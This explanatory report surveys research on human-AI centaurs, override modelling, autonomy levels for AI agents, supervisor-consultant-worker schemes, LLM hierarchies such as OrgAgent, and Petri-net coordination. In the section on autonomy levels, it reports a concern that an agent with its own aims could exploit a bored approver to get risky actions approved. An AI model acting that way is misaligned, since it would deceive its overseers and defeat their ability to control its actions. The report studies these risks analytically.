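The human's cost represents the effort of stepping in or, equivalently, the person's desire to leave the job to the machine. The designer chooses the machine's cost. In a self-driving car, a penalty for being overridden would discourage the machine from forcing the passenger to take the wheel. In an aircraft, the designer might instead reward the machine for safely provoking an override when the operator's attention drifts.

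The human and the machine each model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions made without full information. A POMDP consists of the possible states of the world (S), the available actions (A), the probability that an action leads from one state to another (T), the rewards (R), the possible observations (Ω) and the probability of each observation in each state (O). Because the true state may be hidden, the decision-maker keeps a "belief" (b), which assigns a probability to every state. The two models may differ in any of these probabilities, or in how much a later reward is worth now.

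A Bayes-adaptive POMDP also covers uncertainty about the model itself by treating the model's unknown features, here those of the human, as further hidden facts to learn. The machine starts with a large set of candidate profiles of the human, each with a different bias and override cost. After every round, it reduces the weight of the profiles whose predicted response did not match the person's, and it plans its next proposals using those that remain plausible.

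To predict a response, the machine needs a rule for when people override. Çelikok and colleagues assume a "machine-optimistic" human, who expects the machine to act exactly as they would from the next step onwards. Such a person has only two values to compare. Letting the proposal through is worth Qₕ(bₕ, aₘ), the value, by the human's own lights, of taking action aₘ now and following the human's best plan afterwards. Stepping in is worth Vₕ(bₕ), the value of following the human's best plan from the start, minus the override cost. With a constant cost, the human therefore overrides exactly when

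Vₕ(bₕ) − Qₕ(bₕ, aₘ) > cₕ

Suppose someone values their own plan at 10 and the machine's proposal at 9.8. The proposal is worth 0.2 less to them, so they let it through if stepping in would take 0.21 off the value of their own plan, and override it if stepping in would take off 0.1.

#### The doughnut detour

The paper's main example is a person who prefers a vegan restaurant to a doughnut shop, and a doughnut shop to a noodle café. They have asked an AI to drive them to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes close to a doughnut shop. From a distance the person believes they can resist, but near the shop they give in and later regret it.

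The reversal comes from how the person discounts the future. A typical AI agent uses exponential discounting, multiplying a reward t steps away by λᵗ. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + γt), often describes people better. Suppose the vegan meal is worth twice as much as a doughnut and lies three steps beyond the shop. With exponential discounting and λ = 0.95, the meal counts for about 1.7 times as much as the doughnut at any distance. With hyperbolic discounting and γ = 7.5, it counts for about 1.5 times as much when the shop is ten steps away, but only about half as much when the shop is one step away.

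If the AI ignores this, it takes the shortest route and the person grabs the wheel at the doughnut shop. It can instead anticipate the override and turn off earlier, taking a detour two steps longer. The person would slightly prefer the direct route at that point, but saving two steps may not be worth the trouble of overriding the AI.

Çelikok and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with simulated people. The machine did not know the person's γ or override cost and had to infer both. With a strongly hyperbolic person, the outcome depended on the cost:

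| Human's override cost, cₕ | What the centaur ends up doing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | Goes to the doughnut shop, because the person overrides every attempt to avoid it |
| From 0.21 to about 0.4 | Takes the detour to the vegan restaurant |
| Above about 0.4 | Takes the shortest route to the vegan restaurant, because the person never finds it worth stepping in |

In the middle range, the machine first tried the shortest route, but the person overrode it. The machine then revised its estimate of the person and took the detour in later episodes. With a low γ, the two partners agreed and took the shortest route without any overrides.

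#### When one partner is wrong about the world

A second experiment dealt with mistaken probabilities in a grid world called Food Shelter, where food appears at random places and a shelter sometimes collapses and needs rebuilding. Every move fails 10 per cent of the time, but the simulated human thought that straight moves failed 55 per cent of the time and diagonal moves always failed, and so avoided useful shortcuts. Stepping in carried a penalty of only 0.05 for this human.

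The machine inferred the human's error within about ten of the 100 steps. From then on, it proposed diagonal moves in situations where the human would tolerate them. The centaur scored higher than both the human alone and a "naive" machine that planned as if nobody could overrule it. The naive machine scored lower partly because each override took 0.2 off the score.

With the two models swapped, so that the human was right and the machine wrong, the machine learned from the overrides to behave much as the human would have. This correction depends on a human willing to intervene. Under the override rule, a person with a high enough cost of intervening would have let the same mistakes through, which is how the model represents over-reliance on automation.

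These results show that the planning method works when the machine's model of human behaviour is correct. The simulated people followed the override rule that the machine assumed, and their bias was among the candidates it considered. Real passengers may behave differently, for example by getting annoyed after a third detour or starting to override on principle. Çelikok and colleagues acknowledge that every model of a human is wrong and claim only that some are useful.

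They also found a problem that better planning may not solve. For example, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones, using a sensor that gets less reliable with distance. The machine correctly models the sensor as good and plans to check all the rocks from the starting corner. The human thinks the sensor is very poor, so even after the machine measures a rock as good, the human hardly changes their mind and may refuse to let the rover pick it up. The machine could repeat the measurement until the human is convinced, but that might take longer than driving to every rock.

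Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem and derive conditions under which it gets better or worse. They measure the gap between the two beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When an action changes the world without yielding a new observation, the gap after the action is at most (1 − α) times the gap before it, where α measures how strongly randomness in the world blurs the differences between states. In the rover's world α is zero, since driving does not change the quality of any rock. Only measurements can bring the beliefs together, and each one takes time. So the human's freedom to refuse, which the model guarantees, can leave the AI unable to help even when it is right.

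### Opposite uses of "centaur" and "cyborg"

In management research, "centaur" has come to mean nearly the reverse of a fused decision-maker. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who observed more than 200 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group as they worked on the same strategy problem with generative AI. Writing in Fortune (2026), the researchers report that they analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges. They sorted the consultants into three groups:

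- Centaurs, 14 per cent of the total, decided both what to do and how to do it, and used the AI for selected support tasks. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, received the formula, and did the calculation in Excel.
- Cyborgs, 60 per cent, worked with the AI throughout. They broke the problem into steps, challenged the AI's answers, added data and asked for a new analysis. They still chose the aim, but the AI often shaped how the work got done.
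- Self-automators, 27 per cent, put everything into one or two prompts. Of these, 44 per cent accepted the result without changing a word.

Several of the same researchers had used "centaur" and "cyborg" in this way in a September 2023 working paper, which *Organization Science* published in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). A cyborg, in their sense, might start a sentence and let the AI finish it.

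The consultants called "centaurs" are closer to Engelbart's architect with a computerized clerk than to Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi's organism. The cyborgs are the group closest to that organism. The study found that centaurs gave the most accurate business recommendations, which supports a clear division of labour but provides little support for fusing human and machine.

Other uses of the word "centaur" add to the confusion. *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls anyone assisted by a machine a centaur, including a person driving a car. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an AI model named Centaur, which is not a partnership. Its developers trained it on people's choices in psychological experiments to predict human behaviour.

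### Telling a centaur from a close team

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi draw an example of a centaur's decision as a Petri net, a type of diagram for processes in which several things can happen at once. Circles hold tokens, and a box "fires" only when every circle that feeds into it contains one. In the coloured version, tokens also carry a type. In the example, a box labelled "Assign Task" fires only when it has a planning token from a language model and an approval token from a human.

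The diagram shows that neither party can act alone, which is common in ordinary teams and does not mean that the parties decide together. A cheque that needs two signatures would produce the same diagram, but each signatory decides separately, and nobody thinks the two have become one person. The diagram also fits the shop's owner and the coding agent.

Çelikok and colleagues treat the human and the machine as one agent by looking at the pair from outside. The pair takes a single action in each round, and an observer need not know who chose it. This is convenient for predicting the pair's behaviour, but by the same standard a company or a tennis doubles team would also count as one agent. Çelikok and colleagues themselves call a centaur "essentially a multiagent team". In their model, the human and the machine have different beliefs and costs, and each tries to anticipate or correct the other.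 The pair is therefore a multi-agent system whose members share one set of controls.

Another test is whether the partners could work apart. In *Beyond Human and Machine*, Pareschi writes that the members of a multi-agent system stay functionally independent, so the same agent can join several collaborations, whereas the parts of a centaur depend on each other. Requiring that neither partner can work without the other would exclude almost every current partnership, since the same language model serves millions of people and its users also work without it. But if the partners only have to need each other for a particular task, a surgeon and an anaesthetist would wrongly count as a single agent, because neither can do an operation without the other.

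Philosophers also disagree about whether a tool can be part of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be, if it plays the role that memory plays for others. Critics reply that the notebook only influences a mind that stays inside the head. Pareschi's trading system works the same way whichever view is right, and he concludes that designers of centaurs need not choose between them.

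The most useful test so far comes from *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of chess research. The test is whether, within a single decision, the human's and the AI's contributions become more dependent on each other and the place where the decision is made becomes more unified. This at least rules out some cases, such as an experiment in which researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that were absent from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who improved. The AI influenced the grandmasters' later play but took no part in their decisions, so Ciancarini and Pareschi do not count this as a centaur.

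They also distinguish Kasparov's Advanced Chess, which they consider centaurian in design, from later events in which teams coordinated several people and engines. They regard it as an empirical question whether Advanced Chess players actually fused with their computers or consulted them and then decided alone.

Answering it would require a record of how each decision came about. If one partner was given a complete option and accepted or rejected it, that suggests two decision-makers. This happens at the "Assign Task" box and in every round of the override game. A cyborg consultant who has spent an hour trading half-sentences and half-analyses with an AI may not have faced such a choice until the very end. But the lack of earlier choices doesn't prove that the pair decided as one. Two co-authors may be unable to say who wrote which line, yet either could still refuse to sign the finished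 paper. Unity of decision is probably a matter of degree, and very few human-AI pairs have much of it.

The published classifications are therefore unstable. In 2024 Pareschi classified a swarm of robots directed by a satellite, with a language model and human operators advising on strategy, as clearly a multi-agent system. A year later, he and two co-authors described a very similar system and concluded that its operators and language model formed a "tightly coupled decision unit" when the operators reviewed the model's suggestions. The classification of software that learns to operate applications from its users' feedback also changed, from a borderline case of a centaur to a leading example.

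Switching between modes causes a further problem, because Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi's own definition of an agent requires persistence. If an operator and a language model fuse to settle one difficult route for the robots and then go back to working separately, the centaur lasts only as long as that decision, which may be too short for it to count as an agent.

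## Supervisors, consultants and workers

A centaur that lasts for only one decision can still have a role in a larger system. *An organizational theory for multi-agent interactions* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) sets out the scheme behind the supervisor and consultant roles described earlier. Its third role is the worker, which carries out specific tasks as directed by a supervisor. In the basic version, people are the supervisors, large language models are the consultants, and specialised programs are the workers.

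### One flood, three roles

Borghoff and colleagues use emergency response as one of the scenarios to illustrate the scheme. The details below are invented. At 3 a.m. a river is rising through a town, and the control room is receiving emergency calls, gauge readings and messages from residents. One caller reports that water is coming into a care home on Mill Lane and that the lift has stopped.

The consultant receives all this material as it arrives. It identifies the topics of each message, scores how strongly each one applies, and can merge related reports. For the care home, it might pass on a short record with the address, high scores for "flooding" and "people trapped", and the text of the call. The consultant is allowed to interpret messages, but not to decide whether to send a boat.

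A consultant fails by misreading something or leaving it out. The language model might file the call under building damage because the caller talked mostly about the lift, or merge it with a report from another Mill Lane in the next town. The supervisor may not notice, because the supervisor works from the records, not the hundreds of calls behind them. Keeping the original text with each record lets people check it, but few will have time during a flood.

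The supervisor receives the records and decides what to do about them, including whether to act and which emergency comes first. The supervisor's output is a directive, such as "move the 40 residents to the school on the hill". Supervisors fail by choosing badly or too late, or by approving something they have not read properly. One person can also follow only a limited number of records at once.

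A worker receives a directive and carries it out. In this example, a route planner finds a route from the care home to the school, and a second program sends it to the ambulance crews. The planner can choose the roads but not the destination. It returns either a route or a report that it could not find one. Most workers in the scheme are predictable programs, though some can learn from experience. A worker may also pass a job to a human operator.

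Workers often fail because they follow a directive using bad information. If the planner's map still shows a bridge that the police closed an hour ago, the planner will send the ambulances there. When a worker detects that it has failed, it reports the failure and stops, so a second attempt needs a new request. This delays the response in a flood, but it also prevents a program from replacing the school with a different shelter without notice.

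The order of the roles can vary. In the formal version of the scheme, a request starts with a supervisor and passes through a consultant to a worker. A higher-ranking agent certifies the worker's result as it comes back up. A demonstration that handles financial news starts with the consultant. Both orders make sense in the control room, where work may start with the duty officer asking for an overview of the flooding or with an unsolicited call.

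The same demonstration shows that advising can be close to deciding. Its supervisor is a simple rule that acts if the consultant, a language model, has scored any topic above 0.85. The model has no authority to decide anything, but when its highest score is near 0.85, a small difference in that score can determine whether the supervisor acts.

### Three ways to fill the supervisor's post

The scheme allows three modes of supervision, and a designer can choose a different one for each kind of decision.

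In the first mode, rules replace human judgement. Experts might agree in advance that the system should order an evacuation whenever the river passes four metres and someone reports people trapped in a care home. The rule applies immediately, treats similar cases alike, and can be read by anyone beforehand. But unless the experts anticipated the case, the system will also order an evacuation when several residents depend on ventilators and the journey is more dangerous than the flood.

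In the second mode, a person reads the records and writes the directive. The scheme reserves this mode mainly for new situations and for decisions where a mistake would have very serious consequences. The duty officer might ring the care home, learn that the upper floor is dry and staffed, and send a crew to carry the residents upstairs.

The third is the centaur mode, in which an AI supplies recommendations, risk assessments or possible scenarios and a human uses them to decide. The officer might see estimates of how many residents would be harmed if they moved now, moved at dawn or stayed put.

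An officer who only accepts or rejects finished recommendations remains a separate decision-maker, like the shop's owner with the coding agent. The name "centaur" fits better if the officer and the software rework the plan together, changing the assumed water level and the number of crews until the plan is usable. The AI in this mode is also hard to distinguish from a consultant, since both advise. The best distinction is probably that the consultant reports what is happening, while the supervisor's AI recommends what to do about it, though one language model could do both.

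A "supervisor" therefore need not be a person. This is hard to reconcile with the stated reason for putting people at the top, which is that strategic decisions need ethical reasoning and accountability, and only humans can provide these. In the rule-based mode, the whole process can run with nobody monitoring it. A rule cannot be held accountable for the result, so responsibility has to fall on the people who approved the rule, perhaps years earlier and with a smaller flood in mind. The control room could reasonably let rules close underpasses and still require the officer to decide about the care home.

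*Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* also uses the word "supervisor" inconsistently. It describes the human operators who guide the robot swarm through difficult decisions as more than "mere supervisors", which implies that a supervisor only watches.

### The person as consultant

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "consultant" for the user of an AI agent, as one of five levels of autonomy named after the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It compares the levels using a hypothetical agent that receives the same request at each one, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

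- Operator (level 1): the user plans the research and does much of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page, and acts only on the user's command or approval. Microsoft Copilot is one of their examples.
- Collaborator (level 2): the two draft a plan and divide it. The user might analyse the data while the agent reads reports, and can take over if the agent starts inventing references.
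- Consultant (level 3): the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to edit the work directly.
- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important step. The user might supply a password or confirm the report's format.
- Observer (level 5): the agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and has an emergency off switch, but no other control.

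OpenAI's product called Operator makes its user a collaborator by this scheme, as Feng and colleagues point out.

Consultants and approvers differ partly in what the agent asks them. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks bullet points and asks for a yes or no. An approver can therefore start rubber-stamping requests. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and add that an agent with its own aims could exploit a bored approver to get risky actions approved. For example, an officer who has approved 30 road closures in an hour may well approve the 31st request without noticing that it is for an evacuation.

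They argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. A very capable agent can consult its user at every stage, and a simple one can run alone on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

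Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may run with given tools in a given setting. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, a tester would first run it alone on a set of tasks. If it missed the target score, the tester would run it again with approvals only, then with advice, and so on until it passed.

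This test does not fit their definition very well, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on the agent's abilities, while the definition concerns how much user involvement the developer has planned for. If a developer builds a poor agent and gives its users no control except an off switch, the agent is at level 5 by the definition. In the test, it would fail on its own, and the tester would either assign it a lower level or be unable to help it.

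*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that organisations build in-house, adopts all five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

In this scheme, "user" is a role, like "supervisor". Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The consultant at level 3 could therefore be another program.

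### The AI as consultant

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, describes six levels named after the AI's role, starting with no AI at all. An AI is a tool when a person stays in full control and uses it for routine subtasks, such as checking grammar. As a consultant, it takes on a substantial part of the work, but "only when invoked by a human", for instance to summarise documents or write code. The remaining levels are a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads while a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks, and a fully autonomous agent.

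The human who works with an AI "expert" in this scheme has roughly the job that Feng and colleagues give to a "consultant". A hospital that ordered a "consultant-level" system could therefore receive either a program that waits for the doctors' questions or one that runs the whole job and asks the doctors questions. Morris and colleagues also use "agent" only for the AI at their highest level, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the AI at all five of theirs.

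Morris and colleagues list using a sophisticated recommender system for most of one's entertainment as an example of AI as a consultant. This example is doubtful because someone who opens a video app has in a sense invoked the recommender, but has not asked it for advice in the way one asks a model to summarise a report. The risks Morris and colleagues list for this level, which include over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation, fit an AI that largely chooses what a person sees.

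They agree with Feng and colleagues that more autonomy is not always better. For example, even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, a learner would still need an ordinary car for the driving test. In 2023 they described their top-level example, autonomous personal assistants, as "not yet unlocked". By June 2025, Feng and colleagues could name two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, as examples of the top level of their own scale.

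Confusion about roles affects users as well as researchers. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what the agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling".

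### Language models that supervise language models

In much current agent software, a language model supervises other models. In the usual design, called orchestrator-worker, the supervising model is the orchestrator and writes instructions for several others. In the flood example, an orchestrator might assign one model to summarise calls and another to draft public warnings, then use their answers to decide what to do next. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi object to using a language model for every such step, because a fixed rule could do much of the coordination more cheaply and predictably.

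Slides by Tambe quote advice from the LangGraph toolkit that a growing number of agents can overwhelm a single software supervisor and lead it to make poor decisions. The recommended remedy is to group the agents into specialised teams, each with its own supervisor, and put another supervisor over all the teams. Tambe argues that theories of human organisations may help with such designs because language models share some human limitations, such as imperfect rationality. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate* (2025) likewise calls for adapting organisational theory to machines.

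Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, tested the idea by arranging language models like the staff of a company. Their system has three layers:

- Governance: models acting as chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer plan the work, choose which skills it needs and decide how much effort to spend on it.
- Execution: a drafter writes an answer. On harder tasks a reviewer looks for errors, and a specialist may help with difficult parts.
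- Compliance: a "chief solutions officer" writes the final answer, and a "chief compliance officer" checks its format.

Some of the titles suggest broader duties than the jobs involve. The compliance officer, for example, does not consider whether the answer is lawful, safe or correct. No human holds any of these posts, although people designed the company and chose its tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared this hierarchy with a single model and with a flat team, in which nearly all the same characters discussed the task as equals. They used three language models and three sets of questions. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, MuSR questions concern long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the passage does not answer.

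The hierarchy scored highest with all three models on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0. With GPT-5 mini, for example, the SQuAD 2.0 score was 31 for the single model, 29 for the flat team and 63 for the hierarchy. On MuSR, the hierarchy scored higher than the flat team only with GPT-5 mini (65 to 62). It scored lower with GPT-OSS-120B (60 to 69) and Llama 3.1 8B (34 to 37).

Some of the large gains may come from more concise, better-formatted answers. The SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue scores measure word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply scores lower. A layer that puts answers into the required form could raise the score without improving the reasoning. MuSR counts only whether the answer is right, and on that benchmark the hierarchy had no consistent advantage over agents working as equals.

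Another result is harder to explain by format alone. On SQuAD 2.0 questions that had no answer in the passage, the single models never declined to answer, and the flat teams declined at most 3 per cent of the time. The hierarchies declined between 14 and 40 per cent of the time, depending on the model and on how tightly the experimenters limited its effort. This is an improvement, but even the best hierarchy still answered about 60 per cent of the unanswerable questions. A control room would need a system that is much more reliable at reporting when nobody knows whether the bridge is open.

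The hierarchy also used 46 to 79 per cent fewer tokens than the flat team, but from about four to more than 20 times as many as a single model. Tokens are the units of text that determine the cost of running a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one agent's false claim can spread to the others and gain strength as they discuss it, and that their reviewers cannot fully prevent this. They also found smaller gains on multiple-choice tests. The three models are weak by late-2026 standards, so current systems may not show gains of the same size.

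The table compares who does the work of each role in the different schemes. Only the scheme in the first row uses these three roles, so the assignments in the other rows are interpretations.

| Scheme | Who directs the work | Who advises | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borghoff and colleagues | Rules, a person or a centaur | LLM | Specialised programs |
| Feng and colleagues: user as operator | User | Agent | User, with the agent's help |
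| Feng and colleagues: user as collaborator | User and agent | User and agent | User and agent |
| Feng and colleagues: user as consultant | Agent, after the user's request | User | Agent |
| Feng and colleagues: user as approver | Agent, subject to the user's approval | Nobody, unless the agent is stuck | Agent |
| Feng and colleagues: user as observer | Agent | Nobody | Agent |
| Morris and colleagues: AI as consultant | Person | AI | Person and AI |
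| Morris and colleagues: AI as expert | AI | Person | AI, with a person on some subtasks |
| Orchestrator-worker software | LLM | Often nobody | Other LLMs |
| Wang and colleagues | LLMs as executives | LLMs as reviewer and specialist | LLMs as drafter and solutions officer |

### Guidelines for teams of people and LLM agents

None of these schemes gives much guidance on preparing the people and agents who fill the roles. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) tried to provide this guidance in three stages in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, a paper for AAMAS 2026, the main academic conference on multi-agent systems.

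They began with a workshop for 15 experts, about half from AI and half from fields that study how people work with machines. The experts watched a video of OpenAI's Operator and imagined that their company was building a similar agent that would be a better teammate. They wanted it to explain its abilities at the start, to ask when it was unsure, and not to make payments or change files on its own. One said that nobody wants an explanation "for every click". The experts also thought that existing guidelines focused too much on the AI, and that new ones should treat humans and agents differently because their relationship is unequal.

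Yurrita and colleagues then searched the computing literature, narrowed 241 papers to 93, and extracted 481 recommendations. Few of those papers studied agents, which were still new, so most of the evidence came from studies of people working with language models in general. They combined the recommendations with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines.

In the last stage, ten other experts judged the guidelines, five in a written survey and five while thinking aloud. Each read about a problem between a person and an agent helping with health, coding, legal work or travel, and considered what the guidelines would suggest to prevent it. The researchers discarded one survey because the answers became careless towards the end. They then reworded and merged some guidelines, leaving 24.

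The final guidelines are for the LLM agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the organisation around them. For example, the agent should tell its teammate what it can and cannot do, and the organisation should provide training and audit its teams periodically. The designer and the organisation are not among the scheme's three roles, yet they decide much of what happens in the flood. Someone has to choose which decisions can be left to the rules, and someone has to check afterwards whether the consultant misread any calls.

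The experts had only minor doubts about the guidelines' relevance to coding and legal work, but found them less relevant to travel and health. A person booking a holiday uses an agent briefly and has no organisation to train them or review the results. One expert asked about the travel case, "Who is the team here?" Yurrita and colleagues conclude that the guidelines probably suit workplaces best.

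Experts worried that step-by-step explanations could make people trust the agent more than they should, so the researchers revised its duty from providing "explanations" for checking its output to providing "information". They also moved one task from the agent's human teammate to the team's designer, because it might demand too much of ordinary users even after training.

The study suggests that experts find the guidelines sensible as a checklist. It does not show that the guidelines improve teamwork, because the experts worked from written scenarios and nobody observed a team following them. The sample was also small and recruited through the researchers' own networks. One participant doubted that a guideline on recording what a team learns would work in a real company. The participant said that a database of failures would be very useful, but that people tend to write "really bad documentation".

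## Coordinating the three roles with topics and thresholds

*Beyond Prompt Chaining* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) describes TB-CSPN (Topic-Based Communication Space Petri Net), a software design that connects the supervisor, the consultant and the worker. A language model labels incoming text with topics, and fixed rules then determine what happens. The rules form a coloured Petri net, the kind of diagram that contained the "Assign Task" box.

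### How a coloured Petri net works

A Petri net has circles called places and boxes called transitions, connected by arrows. The state of the system at any moment is the arrangement of tokens in the places. A transition such as "Assign Task" can fire only when every place with an arrow leading to it holds a token. Firing removes a token from each of those places and puts new tokens in the places its outgoing arrows lead to.

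Tokens in an ordinary net are all alike, but each token in a coloured net carries data of a certain type, or "colour", and each place accepts only one type. A transition can also have a guard, which is a condition that the data must meet before the transition can fire.

Suppose the flood control room has one place for reports, one for approvals and one for orders. A report token contains an address and a score for "people trapped". An approval token contains an address and the duty officer's name. The report and approval places feed a transition called "Send boat", whose guard requires a score above 0.85 and the same address on both tokens. A report about the care home on Mill Lane arrives with a score of 0.95, but the transition doesn't fire until the officer approves a boat for that address. It then uses up both tokens and puts an order in the third place.

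A programmer could write this as a simple "if" statement, but the net makes some properties easy to see. The transition consumes the approval when it fires, so the same approval cannot authorise a second boat. If a language model writes "approved" in a report, the output is still a report and cannot enter the approvals place. Transitions that need different tokens can fire in any order or at the same time, which suits a control room where several crews work at once.

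Software can also search the states a net can reach for deadlocks, in which work is unfinished but no transition can fire, and for places where tokens pile up without limit. The search gets harder as the net grows because the number of states can grow exponentially, a problem engineers call state-space explosion. Ten independent agents that can each be idle, busy or waiting have 59,049 combined states (3 to the power of 10), and 20 have about 3.5 billion.

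### Layers and topics

*Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* divides the places of a net into three layers. The surface layer connects to the outside world through screens, sensors and links to other software. The observation layer converts messages and routes them. The computation layer makes decisions, allocates resources and produces the output. Token types keep the layers separate. For example, a transition in the observation layer might accept only "parsed commands", so raw data cannot skip conversion.

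*Beyond Prompt Chaining* matches the layers to the three roles, with supervisors at the surface, consultants in the observation layer and workers in the computation layer. This fits poorly with the earlier account, which put decisions in the computation layer, including the "Assign Task" box with its human approval. The duty officer's decision would therefore belong in the bottom layer in the earlier account but in the top layer in *Beyond Prompt Chaining*. It is probably best to treat the layers as stages in processing a message and the roles as levels of authority, without expecting them to line up.

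The topics that the consultant scores also link the agents to one another. Agents register with groups, each devoted to one topic, and a message from one member on that topic reaches all the active members. For example, an ambulance dispatch program could register for "people trapped" without specifying which program reads the calls, and the control room could add a second call-reading program without changing the dispatch program. In their organisational theory, Borghoff and colleagues also use thresholds to control when a new topic emerges and which agents take part.

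The idea of coordinating programs that have no information about each other is much older than language models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Linda, a 1985 system in which programs leave and collect data in a shared space without naming one another.

### Three news items

The financial news demonstration uses a model such as GPT-4.1 as the consultant. With the supervisor's threshold set at 0.85, three sample items lead to two directives.

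| News item | Topics and scores | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve signals a possible rate rise | Market volatility 0.9, Fed policy 0.8 | Yes |
| Retail stocks do badly despite holiday sales | Retail sector 0.7, consumer spending 0.5 | No |
| Technology shares surge on a new AI chip | AI sector 0.9, tech momentum 0.6 | Yes |

For the chip story, the directive is "Monitor AI sector for strategic repositioning." The worker then logs or simulates the action, so no money changes hands. The software records the topics, the threshold and the directive at each step, so an auditor can later see why the retail story led to no action.

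An investor who also wants to hear about the retail sector could lower the threshold to 0.65 without changing the model's instructions. In a chain of prompts, the same preference might be spread across several prompts, and a developer would have to rewrite them and check what else had changed.

The meaning of a score of 0.9 is less clear. *Beyond Prompt Chaining* describes the scores in some places as the model's confidence and in another as relevance based on potential market impact. A story that is clearly about retail but unlikely to move the market would score high for confidence and low for relevance. The threshold also depends on the model scoring stories consistently, which the evaluation did not measure.

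Borghoff and colleagues consider it an advantage that the system takes no action, rather than a wrong one, when a topic's score is wrongly low. This is reasonable for an investor who can miss a story without much harm, but in the flood, doing nothing is often a mistake.

### One model call or three

To evaluate the design, Borghoff and colleagues ran 30 news items through both TB-CSPN and a pipeline in the style of the LangGraph toolkit. TB-CSPN called a language model once per item, to extract the topics. The other pipeline called a model three times per item, once each for the consultant, the supervisor and the worker.

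| Measure | TB-CSPN | LangGraph-style pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per item | 1 | 3 |
| Average time per item | 0.301 seconds | 0.802 seconds |
| Items per minute | 199.5 | 74.8 |
| Estimated cost of 1,000 items | $30 | $90 |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |

The first four rows are nearly a single result. Dividing 60 seconds by the average time gives almost exactly the reported number of items per minute, and the cost estimate follows from the number of calls. Each call accounts for roughly 0.3 seconds in either pipeline, so nearly all the difference comes from making one call instead of three, which the experimenters chose when they designed the pipelines.

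They argue that the comparison is fair because LangGraph needs a language model for every coordination decision, but the toolkit's documentation contradicts this. LangChain's *Graph API* (August 2025 copy) explains that the steps of a LangGraph workflow and the links between them are functions, which can contain a language model or "just good ol' code". A developer could therefore put the 0.85 rule into one of those functions and make one call per item in LangGraph too.

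The test does show that using a language model where a simple rule would do is wasteful, and developers who route every message through a model could save money by using rules in those cases. It provides no evidence for Petri nets in particular, since an "if" statement would save the same two calls. TB-CSPN's own software includes a plain rule engine, which Borghoff and colleagues present as equivalent to its Petri net engines.

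None of the measures covers the quality of the directives. The two extra calls might have led to better judgements, for example that weak retail sales matter more when interest rates are about to rise. Testing this would require comparing both pipelines' directives with the choices of experienced analysts, especially for stories with scores close to 0.85.

The comparison also did not test human supervision, because the supervisor was the rule. Borghoff and colleagues report that manual overrides added less than 300 milliseconds in their prototype. This must be the software's processing time, since nobody can read and consider a news story that quickly. How often people would override the rule, and how often they would be right to, is still unknown.

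### From 10 agents to 100

The first version of *Beyond Prompt Chaining*, from July 2025, left larger numbers of agents for future work. Borghoff and colleagues soon added a test with 10 to 100 agents. The success rate stayed above 90 per cent and was 92 per cent with 100 agents. Throughput rose by 11.2 per cent. Memory use per agent fell from 2.12 to 0.21 megabytes, which they describe as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

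Memory per agent falls mostly because the program's fixed memory use of about 21 megabytes is divided among more agents. Ten agents at 2.12 megabytes each use 21.2 megabytes in total, and the reported total for 100 agents is 21.5. This increase in the total is more informative than the fall per agent. The 90 extra agents needed about 0.3 megabytes, or some 3 kilobytes each, which is roughly a page of plain text.

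The agents can be this small because they are stateless between cycles. An agent keeps nothing after finishing with a token, and the tokens carry everything the next step needs. This is hard to reconcile with the same authors' requirement that agents persist, which they used against LangChain and AutoGen.

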